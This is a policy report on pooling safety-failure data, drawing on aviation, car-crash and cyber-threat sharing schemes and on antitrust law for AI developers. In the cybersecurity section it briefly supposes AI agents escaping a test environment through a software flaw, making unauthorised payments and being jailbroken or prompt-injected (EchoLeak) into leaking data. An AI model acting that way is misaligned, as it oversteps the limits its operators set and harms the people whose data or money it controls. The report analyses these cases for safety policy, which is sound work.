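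The protection has exceptions. The FAA may publish a de-identified summary to explain why it wants to change a rule. It may also disclose information to correct an unsafe condition that would otherwise continue, to support a criminal investigation, or to comply with the law on threats to civil aviation. The order for each programme can add other exceptions.

Part 193 also has two gaps that a contributor might overlook. It limits disclosure but has no rule on whether the FAA may use the information to penalise the company that supplied it, so any protection from penalties has to come from another rule or policy. It also covers only the copy that the FAA receives through the protected programme. It does not protect the original records in the airline's own files, or the same facts if they reach the agency by another route.

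Under one provision, everything a company submits while the order is in force stays protected even if the FAA later withdraws the protection for new submissions, which gives contributors some certainty.

### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that crosses under the approach to runway 33. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chair testified that a helicopter over the eastern shoreline at the maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an arriving airliner (Homendy, 2026).

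Six weeks after the accident, the NTSB announced that existing data contained thousands of earlier close encounters. Michigan Public (2025) reported 15,214 between October 2021 and December 2024, when the airport handled 944,179 commercial operations. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

The larger number, which works out to 390 a month, depends on a loose definition. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) gives the same rate for encounters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Price led the NTSB's review, which compared safety data from several sources.

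| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from people | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | More than 18 a year |
| Collision-avoidance units on aircraft | Commands to the crew to climb or descend | 15 a month |
| ARIA, an FAA tracking system | Within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| PDARS, another FAA tracking system | Within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
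| PDARS | Within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |

The PDARS rates correspond to totals of 4,067 and 348 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025. The totals and rates imply only about 62 months of data in that 86-month period, so the record probably has gaps. FlightGlobal quoted Homendy as saying that the 15,214 encounters came from a voluntary reporting system the FAA "could have used any time". The matching rate suggests they came instead from ARIA, which uses radar and other tracking data. The FAA had access to them in either case.

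No single source was enough. People filed only about one report for every four encounters within 500 feet, but the reports described problems that later contributed to the accident, including poor radio communication, one controller doing two jobs and helicopters flying too high. The collision-avoidance units suppress commands to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

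Nobody acted because "the pattern was missed," Price told the board. Price said there was no standard definition of a close encounter, and some of these systems were not used to track close encounters before the accident. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reported that the FAA mostly reviewed events one at a time and asked whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter at 200 feet could pass just beneath an airliner without breaking one.

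Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had triggered collision warnings. Nearly half of the helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the route's altitude limits at least once, but the Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, and its safety system showed no near misses in the area. The FAA requires airlines to share information about hazards with outside organisations, but its guidance for its own air traffic division contains no such requirement.

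A local helicopter working group saw the danger and proposed changes to Route 4, which the FAA did not adopt. FAA rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, but the agency could not show the NTSB a record of any such review. Staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and Price said managers often discouraged reports because they "made the facility look bad".

The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists the FAA's failure to review available data regularly and to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. The report makes 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

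This is strong evidence that pooling data does not alone make an industry safe. ASIAS already drew on several of the sources Price reviewed, and it supplied the investigators' first estimates of close encounters. Procedures changed quickly once someone used the data. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use, and three days later the FAA removed that part from its charts. The same analysis had been possible for years, but nobody had both the job of doing it and the authority to demand a response.

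### How carmakers pool data

The carmakers' scheme is the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, formed it with manufacturers in 2018. It has 11 members, including Toyota, Ford, General Motors and Hyundai, but not Tesla, Volkswagen or BMW.

NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* describes a partnership in which each member has one vote and decisions require consensus. NHTSA also has one vote, with no special authority over the work. The Department of Transportation pays the full cost, while manufacturers contribute data and staff time and can leave at any time. These terms make it easy to join, but the consensus rule also lets any member block a study that might embarrass it.

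The manufacturers submit less sensitive data than one might expect. For each vehicle, they list the driver-assistance features it had when it left the factory, when they built and delivered it, and whether it went to a private buyer or a fleet. They do not submit records of how the braking software behaved. Information about failures comes from police crash reports, which the Michigan State Police supply for their state and NHTSA supplies for 15 others.

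MITRE then combines the two sets of data. Manufacturers use different names for similar features, so MITRE first translates these into standard terms. It also standardizes the states' crash reports, such as by converting "right rear bumper" into a position on a clock face. It then matches vehicles to crashes by vehicle identification number. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) started with 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. Matching them produced 7.7 million crashed vehicles, 2.1 million of which were in the types of crash under study.

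No manufacturer can see the pooled data, but MITRE sends each one aggregate results to compare with its own vehicles. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues describe a binding charter and legal agreements that set out what the data may be used for. MITRE (2025) says the data are "never used for competitive advantage".

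PARTS also requires every result to include data from at least three manufacturers. If a result covered only two, either could subtract its own figures and learn its rival's exactly. With three, a manufacturer that does this learns only the combined figures of the other two.

### Measuring crashes without knowing the miles

To find out whether automatic emergency braking works, researchers need to compare cars that have it with cars that don't. Crash counts alone would be misleading, because one group may be driven more. The first PARTS study lacked reliable mileage data, so it used another type of crash as the denominator.

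Automatic braking should stop a car from running into the one ahead, but it should have little effect on how often other drivers run into the back of it. The number of times that a group of cars is hit from behind therefore gives a rough measure of how much it is on the road. In this method, called quasi-induced exposure, the reduction in crashes is:

Reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with braking) / (striking ÷ struck, without braking)

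"Striking" is the number of cars that hit the vehicle ahead, and "struck" is the number that were hit from behind. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

| Cars | Striking | Struck | Striking ÷ struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without automatic braking | 8,000 | 10,000 | 0.80 |
| With automatic braking | 6,120 | 15,000 | 0.408 |

The reduction is 1 − 0.408/0.80, or 49%. Comparing the raw counts would have given a reduction of only 24%, because the cars with automatic braking spent more time on the road. The real studies also adjust for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

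The method would exaggerate the benefit if cars with automatic braking stopped so sharply that other drivers hit them more often. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested this with mileage for 8.6 million vehicles from nine manufacturers. Per mile, other drivers hit the cars with automatic braking no more often than those without it, and possibly less often. The study also found that some safety analyses needed only monthly or annual mileage, so manufacturers did not have to share sensitive records of individual trips for them.

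### What the studies found

The main result has been stable as the pool has grown.

| Study | Vehicles | Reduction in rear-end crashes with automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 million | 49% overall, 53% for crashes with injuries |
| January 2025 | 98 million | 49% overall, rising from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models |
| November 2025 | 98 million | 49.1% overall, 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries |

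The November figures come from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). The uncertainty around the main estimate is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50% in the 2022 study. A warning without automatic braking reduced crashes by only 16%.

The larger pool helped most with smaller effects. In 2022 the researchers could not detect any benefit from automatic braking for pedestrians. In January 2025, with nearly three times as much data, they measured a 9% reduction in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Newer systems may also have worked better, so the extra data may not be the only reason the researchers found a benefit.

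A big manufacturer can learn a good deal without its rivals' data. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reported on a study of more than 700,000 crashes by General Motors and the University of Michigan, which found that GM's automatic braking reduced injury crashes by 57%. That is close to the PARTS estimate, although the two studies define injury crashes differently. GM hardly needed pooled data to measure a large effect on a common type of crash, but it did need them to know whether 57% was better or worse than the rest of the industry.

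PARTS's latest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for weak spots in automatic braking by identifying conditions in which cars with the feature make up an unusually large share of those that hit the vehicle ahead. It found this pattern for older drivers, on curved roads and on wintry surfaces. Engineers can investigate these conditions, but the pattern does not prove that automatic braking failed in them.

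PARTS can tell whether a car had a feature, but not whether the feature was switched on at the time of a crash. The data are also old by the time results appear. The study published in August 2026 covers crashes only up to September 2023. The results name no manufacturer, so a car buyer cannot use them to find out whose brakes work best.

### Compulsory crash reports for automated driving

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated vehicles or advanced driver assistance. The order covers Tesla, which is not a member of PARTS. NHTSA publishes the reports with the company's name and details of each crash.

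A company can claim that parts of a crash report, such as the software version and the written account of what happened, are confidential business information. Engineers at a rival company may then learn that a car hit a parked truck at night, but not which software was driving or what it did beforehand. They often need those details to check for the same fault.

The published reports also omit miles driven, so readers can't calculate crash rates from them. Suppose one company has 60 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 20 crashes in 2 million miles. The first has three times as many crashes, but the second has more than three times the crash rate. Someone who sees only the reports would wrongly conclude that the second company is safer.

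Researchers can try to fill the gap with mileage from the companies and a benchmark for human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, derived such benchmarks from police-reported crashes. The researchers all worked for Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, so they had an interest in the comparison. A fair comparison is also difficult. PARTS notes that automated vehicles drive only in certain areas and conditions, and that their crashes have a different reporting threshold from those of ordinary cars.

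Compulsory reports identify companies and individual events, while PARTS provides rates without company names. Neither gives competitors the full record of how a system failed.

### What AI developers could copy

PARTS, the carmakers' program, is the closer precedent for rival AI developers, because its members make competing products and compare them on the same kinds of crash. ASIAS, the airlines' program, is closer to what deployers of a single AI model might build, because airlines use the same aircraft types and airports and so face many of the same hazards.

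Developers could copy several features of these programs with little change. A host could hold their data and show each developer only its own figures and the pooled results. It could also translate their different labels for failures into common terms, as MITRE does for braking systems. The mileage study suggests that the denominator for a failure rate can be simple. A monthly count of runs for each model version may be enough, and would reveal far less than traces.

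The rule of three would be harder to apply to AI. Many carmakers sell small SUVs, but most AI agent deployments depend on the three model providers that Trout and colleagues counted. A result based on those three would satisfy the rule, but each provider could subtract its own share to get the combined figure for the other two. If one of the two had many more users, that figure would mostly describe that one. Adding smaller developers would help only if they had enough runs to affect the total.

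The biggest obstacle to applying the PARTS model to AI is that PARTS relies on outcomes recorded by someone other than the manufacturer. A police officer writes the crash report, so the manufacturer has no say in whether the crash counts. When a chatbot gives a customer the wrong return period, nobody files a report. The developer has to detect the failure itself, and a developer that looks harder will find more, so the most careful developer in the pool could appear to have the worst model. Control incidents, in which an agent clearly oversteps its limits, are easier to count, but detecting them still depends on the developer's own monitoring. A fair comparison would require the host to apply the same detection method to every developer's runs, so it would need access to much more sensitive data than a list of car features.

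An AI pool would also have to work faster. A car safety study that appears almost three years after the last crash it covers is still useful, but developers replace their models much sooner than drivers replace cars.

Both schemes also depend on government. The FAA and the Department of Transportation pay for them, and NHTSA supplies most of the crash reports. Part 193 works only because a statute lets the FAA withhold what companies give it. AI developers could hire a host and agree on rules by contract, but the contract could not bind a regulator that did not sign it or stop a court from ordering a company to produce its records. The Reagan airport case shows that government involvement is not enough on its own. An AI pool would also need a named team to look for patterns, and each member would have to say within a set time what it will do about them.

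## Cyber threat sharing, its legal protection, and antitrust law for AI rivals

The aviation rules in Part 193 protect only information that a company gives to the FAA, while US cybersecurity law also protects information that companies give one another. When firms exchange warnings about attacks, a 2015 statute protects them from lawsuits, public-records requests and antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. AI developers can use this protection for information that fits the statute's definitions, but most failure telemetry does not, so ordinary antitrust law applies when they share it.

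### How sector centres pass on warnings

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is a hub through which organisations in one sector warn each other of attacks. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* gives water, finance and healthcare as examples. The centres grew out of a 1998 presidential directive, and the finance industry opened its own, FS-ISAC, the following year. Most are non-profits funded by their members, many of which compete.

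Suppose a bank's employees receive an email with a malicious attachment. The bank's security team records the sender's domain, the address of the server the malware contacts, and a hash (a short string that identifies the file). It sends these to the ISAC with a note on how the attack works. The ISAC's analysts check the report, remove the bank's name if the bank asks, and send the warning to the other members. A second bank can then load the domain, server address, and hash into its filters and block the attack without knowing which bank reported it.

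A written alert can take hours because people have to draft and check it. Machines can share warnings faster if everyone uses the same format, as they do in the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment, which then sends and receives warnings in real time.

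The sender decides how widely recipients may share a warning by giving it a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard that security teams use worldwide.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need it |
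| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels are a convention, but the 2015 statute gives them some legal force. Under it, a company that receives threat information from the government must respect any lawful restriction the original sender placed on that information.

AI developers could adopt the labels unchanged. A general description of a new attack on chatbots might be Green, and a working prompt that still defeats a rival's model might be Red. A hash is enough to block one exact file, but blocking a prompt is harder because an attacker can reword it endlessly. A developer that receives a prompt therefore has to test its own model and repair the underlying weakness.

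### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, allows any company to share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with another company or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise prohibit it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), is also called CISA.

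The U.S. Code (2020) defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify such things as security vulnerabilities, methods of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, methods of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused. A security control is a safeguard for the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data.

A defensive measure is a technique, signature, device or other step that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. The Act's current text, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm someone else's system. A company may therefore share a filter rule, but the Act does not protect it for sharing a tool that attacks the attacker's computers.

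Both definitions depend on the term "cybersecurity threat", which means an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. An action that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service does not count.

A company that shares qualifying information gets several protections.

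| Protection | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing or receiving the information in line with the Act | Sharing with the government generally has to go through a designated federal process |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange the information and help each other deal with threats | No cover for exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition |
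| Public records | Federal and state agencies do not release the information on request | The original records in the company's files get no such protection |
| Regulation | Agencies may not use the information to take action against the company's lawful activities | They may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules |
| Legal privilege | Giving the information to the government does not waive privilege or trade-secret protection | The information must qualify under the Act |

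Part 193 has no equivalent limit on regulators. The antitrust protection also differs from anything in the airline and car schemes because it applies when two rivals talk directly, without a host or government agency between them.

In return, before a company shares an indicator, it must remove any personal information that it knows about and that has no direct bearing on the threat. In the bank's case, the attacker's email address can stay, but the names of the employees who received the message should go. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal data shared in violation of the Act. Personal information would be harder to remove from an AI trace, because the attacker's instructions may sit in the middle of a customer's own documents.

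### A law with days left to run

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025 during a Senate dispute. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported that Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February. This renewal ran until 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date, covering the gaps (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

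In early December 2026 the Act is therefore still in force, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it again. The best chance of a long renewal is the annual defence bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported in November that the House version would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress to adopt the House's text, arguing that defenders need to share warnings faster because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly.

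The Act has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked any long-term renewal without a provision to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials.

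The uncertainty seems to have done less damage than critics feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence on attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Established groups can rely on their existing contracts, habits and trust. A pool for AI failures would start without these, so it would depend more on the law.

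### Legal protection and actual participation

Legal protection has not been enough to make companies contribute. The Record reported that AIS participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, even though the Act was in force throughout. This happened mainly because a key federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns, but CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

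The volume later recovered, rising from 1 million indicators and defensive measures in 2023 to 10 million in 2024, according to CyberScoop. Most of the increase came from one unnamed private company, which added more than 4 million to each of the system's two collections. The company supplied 89% of the collection that goes to the public side and 83% of the federal one. If the 10 million is the sum of the two collections, everyone else contributed about 1.4 million, not much more than the 2023 total.

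The DHS inspector general found in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) that CISA had met the Act's requirements but had no final plan for AIS after the Act expired. An AI pool would also depend on a few contributors, because a few developers handle most of the runs. If one of them left, the pool could suddenly lose most of its data. A rising count of contributions would also be weak evidence that the other developers had found a reason to take part.

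### Three kinds of AI failure under the Act

The Act does not mention AI. Daniel told Roll Call that its definitions could arguably cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he wanted Congress to add terms for new threats such as distillation attacks. In such an attack, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. Whether the current definitions apply depends on the type of failure.

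| Failure | Does the Act cover information about it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker's prompt makes a shop's chatbot reveal other customers' orders | Yes |
| A user's prompt makes a chatbot write something its developer forbids | Doubtful |
| An agent, without instructions to do so, uses a software flaw to leave its test environment | Probably, for the flaw and the method |
| An agent makes an unauthorised payment with access that its operator gave it | Probably not |
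| A chatbot invents a return period | No |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. If an attacker uses one to steal data, the prompt is a method of defeating a security control, and the developer can share it under the Act. EchoLeak, in which a malicious email could make Microsoft's assistant reveal confidential data, would easily qualify. The answer is less clear if someone persuades a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, because the model has failed but nobody has damaged a system or taken protected data from it. A court might decide that the safety rules are not a security control under the Act, or that the user only broke the product's consumer terms of service. A developer could argue that the prompt is evidence of a vulnerability because it might also work on a model with access to private data.

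**An agent that exceeds its task unprompted.** The definition of a threat does not require a human attacker or a hostile motive, but it does require an "unauthorised effort", which is an awkward description of an agent that a company runs on its own computers. It is easier for the developer to rely on the vulnerability involved, which counts as an indicator in its own right. If an agent escapes through a flaw in its test environment, the developer can share the flaw and the steps that exploited it. The Act is much less likely to cover the model's reasoning or training history, which could explain why the agent tried to escape. Other developers would therefore learn which flaw to fix without learning how to train a model that doesn't exploit it. Some control incidents, such as the unauthorised payment, fall outside the Act altogether because the agent defeated no security control.

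**A model that gives false answers.** In the lamp case, the chatbot gave a customer the wrong return period, although nobody had attacked the shop and no safeguard had failed. The indicator definition doesn't cover this kind of error, even if many shops have the same fault. If an attacker had planted false information in the shop's files, the result would change, but the protected information would be about the attack. Most failure telemetry probably records ordinary mistakes, so the Act leaves most of a potential pool of AI failure data unprotected.

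A company also cannot protect a whole trace under the Act by including one indicator in it. The Act covers only the information needed to describe the threat, so the company would have to separate the attack from the rest of the run before sharing it.

### The planned AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread information on threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

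Some in the industry doubted that it needed a new body. IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's information-sharing centre, argued for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the government also wanted to avoid duplicating private groups. The plan for a new body was then still "a pre-decisional memo", Nextgov reported, and Andersen knew of no launch date.

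The government has since launched a different scheme that serves some of the same purpose. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, a proposal that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy compared to the AI-ISAC. The White House announced it in July as GOLD EAGLE. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), it brings together AI developers, including makers of open models, and providers of essential services to share the software flaws they discover and avoid duplicating work.

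GOLD EAGLE deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in other software, so a report that an AI agent had deleted a customer's database would have no obvious place in it. Its structure is still relevant to a shared pool of AI failure reports because it uses a neutral host. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the clearinghouse collects and ranks reports, then passes some of them to a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute is a federally funded research centre, like those that MITRE operates, and generally may not compete with private industry. Its platform has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 2020 and accepts some reports anonymously.

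Using a trusted host still leaves legal questions open. K&L Gates, a law firm, warned companies not to assume that sending a report to a university-run platform counts as sharing with the federal government under the 2015 Act. If it doesn't, the company may not get some of the protections it expected. The institute must also fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the defence department, which could conflict with a contributor's wish for confidentiality. When the firm published its analysis in late July, the government had not yet explained what confidentiality rules would apply.

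Responsibility for AI security has spread across the government. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported in November that CISA had no visible role in the White House's new AI task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. An AI company that wants to share a warning would have to work out which body to tell and which legal protections apply to sharing with each.

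### How an exchange of information can break antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition. The main provisions are Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the US and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union in Europe. Competitors can break either law by exchanging information, even if they don't agree on a price.

Suppose three developers each plan to release a model in March. Each would rather wait until June but fears losing customers to the other two. If they tell each other their plans in confidence and one moves to June, the others can safely follow. Sharing the plans removes the uncertainty that kept them competing, so customers wait three months longer even though the developers never agreed to delay.

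The US Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969). Cardboard box makers had told each other, on request, the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers. They had not agreed to stick to those prices, but together they supplied about 90% of the market in the southeastern United States, and the Court found that the exchange broke the law. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court added that exchanging information is not automatically illegal and can make markets work better, so judges have to weigh its likely effects.

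They look mainly at the following:

- **Type of data.** Prices, costs, output and future plans carry the most risk, and technical information carries less.
- **Age.** Current or future figures are more useful for coordination than old ones.
- **Aggregation.** A total for many firms reveals less than figures for each firm.
- **Access.** Data that customers can also see may help them choose, while data that only sellers see may help the sellers coordinate.
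- **Concentration.** Rivals can follow each other's moves more easily in a market with few sellers.

An AI pool could not rely on a neutral host and de-identified data alone to protect its contributors from antitrust claims, as the case against Agri Stats shows. Agri Stats collected detailed figures on prices, costs and output from meat processors and sold them reports on the industry. It competed with none of the processors and left their names out of its reports. The Justice Department sued the company in September 2023, alleging that the participating processors accounted for more than 90% of US sales of broiler chickens and turkeys and over 80% of pork sales, and that Agri Stats kept its reports from the companies that buy meat. In May 2024 a federal court refused to dismiss the case, which meant that the exchange could be unlawful if the government proved its allegations.

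### The loss of the US safe harbours

Until 2023, companies had a numerical test to follow. Guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued for healthcare in the 1990s described surveys that they would normally not challenge, and firms in other industries used them too. To qualify, a survey of prices or costs had to meet these conditions:

- a third party managed it;
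- the data were more than three months old;
- each published figure drew on at least five contributors, none of which made up more than 25% of it;
- nobody could work out an individual contributor's figures.

The Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in February 2023, calling them too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 both agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Surveys that meet the old conditions have not become illegal, but companies no longer have the agencies' assurance that such surveys are safe.

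A pool of leading AI developers would have failed the old healthcare standard. Trout and colleagues estimate that three model providers account for over 80% of agent deployments. If their shares do not overlap, they average almost 27%, so at least one provider must exceed the 25% limit in any figure that reflects the whole market. The carmakers' rule of at least three contributors would not have met the standard either, although PARTS handles crash data, not prices.

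More recent enforcement gives some clues to what the agencies accept. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The settlement would let RealPage train its models on landlords' private data only if the data were at least 12 months old. This rule would bind only one company, and that company deals in prices, but a lawyer advising an AI pool would notice that 12 months is four times the age the old guidelines required.

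### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

The position is much clearer for technical warnings. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that a threat signature is highly technical and very different from a price or a production plan. The statement came before the 2015 Act, so the agencies' reasoning would still apply if the Act expired.

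The Internet Governance Project (2026) goes further and calls the legal barriers to cyber sharing a "myth". It argues that companies stay away because government clearinghouses fail to provide useful information in time. Participation in AIS collapsed while the Act's protections were in full force, which supports this explanation. But "myth" is too strong, because the agencies' statement only describes what they are likely to do and does not stop a customer or a state from suing. Only the Act gives companies an antitrust defence against private plaintiffs, who can recover three times their losses under US law.

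An AI failure report can be much like a threat signature. For example, one developer might tell another that a certain type of error message makes its agents repeat a payment, and send a test that reproduces the fault. This information is technical and does not include prices or plans. The agencies' reasoning should apply almost as strongly to such a report, although the 2014 statement covers only cyber threats.

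### The European guidelines

The European Commission published new guidelines on cooperation between competitors in June 2023, with a long chapter on exchanging information. The guidelines treat some exchanges as restrictions "by object", which means the Commission does not have to prove any effect on the market. These can include exchanges of pricing intentions, production plans, business strategy and future product features that matter to customers. A disclosure at a single meeting may be enough, and so may an exchange through a third party. A company that receives such information from a rival should object clearly or report it, since the Commission will otherwise presume that the company took the information into account.

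The guidelines set no general age at which data become harmless, because this depends on how quickly the market changes. They recommend safeguards, such as having an independent party collect the data and return only aggregated results.

Europe also has a close precedent for competitors who discuss safety. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over technical meetings with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three carmakers had the technology to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. They avoided competing to exceed the legal minimum by exchanging sensitive information and reaching an understanding on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. But the Commission accepted their common design for the filler neck and their discussions of quality standards for the fluid.

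### Failure rates, release dates and safety spending

These rules lead to different answers for three kinds of information that AI developers might want to exchange.

| Information | Antitrust risk | Lower-risk form |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | Low for past, pooled figures, and higher for current figures by company | A host publishes results for older model versions |
| Release dates | High for unannounced dates | Each developer announces its own date publicly |
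| Safety spending | High for future budgets, and moderate for past totals | A host publishes an old, industry-wide total, if there are enough contributors |

Failure rates measure quality, and developers compete on quality. If a developer learns privately that its rivals' agents fail twice as often as its own, it has less reason to improve. Pooled rates for past versions pose much less risk to competition. Developers replace models within months, so these rates may quickly lose most of their competitive value while remaining useful to engineers. But because there are so few large developers, pooling does little to hide each one's rate.

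Publishing the rates would further reduce the antitrust risk, since customers could use them to choose a model. But public rankings discourage reporting, which is one reason to keep names out of the results, as ASIAS does. A developer pool could partly avoid this conflict by sharing mainly descriptions of failures and tests that reproduce them. These reveal less about which developer is ahead than rates do, and they help rivals more directly with repairs.

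Sharing an unannounced release date is the clearest example of exchanging plans for future competition, which the 2015 Act does not protect and the European guidelines warn against. A developer that needs to tell a rival that a fault is urgent can describe the fault and give its planned disclosure date without revealing when its next model will be released.

US courts have been unreceptive to the kind of argument developers might make for a shared delay, that it would make everyone safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

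Exchanging figures on safety spending raises the same problem as the diesel case. Suppose a developer devotes 10% of its computing power to safety work and learns that both of its main rivals devote 5%. It could now cut its own share to 5% without falling behind. The exchange might instead embarrass the rivals into spending more, but a court would look at what the companies did with the figures. An agreement to spend at least 10% would be easier to defend than an understanding that nobody needs to exceed 5%, though even the 10% agreement could raise antitrust questions if it increased costs or delayed products. A developer can avoid most of this risk by publishing its own figure.

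### The lawsuit over slowing down, and the request for a waiver

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. The Associated Press reported that month that the subscribers regard the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as an illegal agreement among competitors.

The subscribers' case is difficult to make. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough by itself. US law also generally allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would limit competition. Public calls for legislation are therefore much easier to defend than a private understanding to hold back a model. The allegations concern the pace of development, not the exchange of failure data,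 but may still make company lawyers more cautious about any meeting between developers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Each view is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. Developers can already exchange technical descriptions of failures at fairly low legal risk, and members of the Frontier Model Forum do so under an agreement with antitrust safeguards. Developers that want to coordinate when they train or release models have much more reason to seek legal protection first.

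When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists about a formal exemption in November 2026, most of those who answered opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect agreements that have little to do with safety, particularly in a market with so few large developers. Guidance could specify which failure data rivals may exchange, how old the figures should be and how many contributors a result needs.

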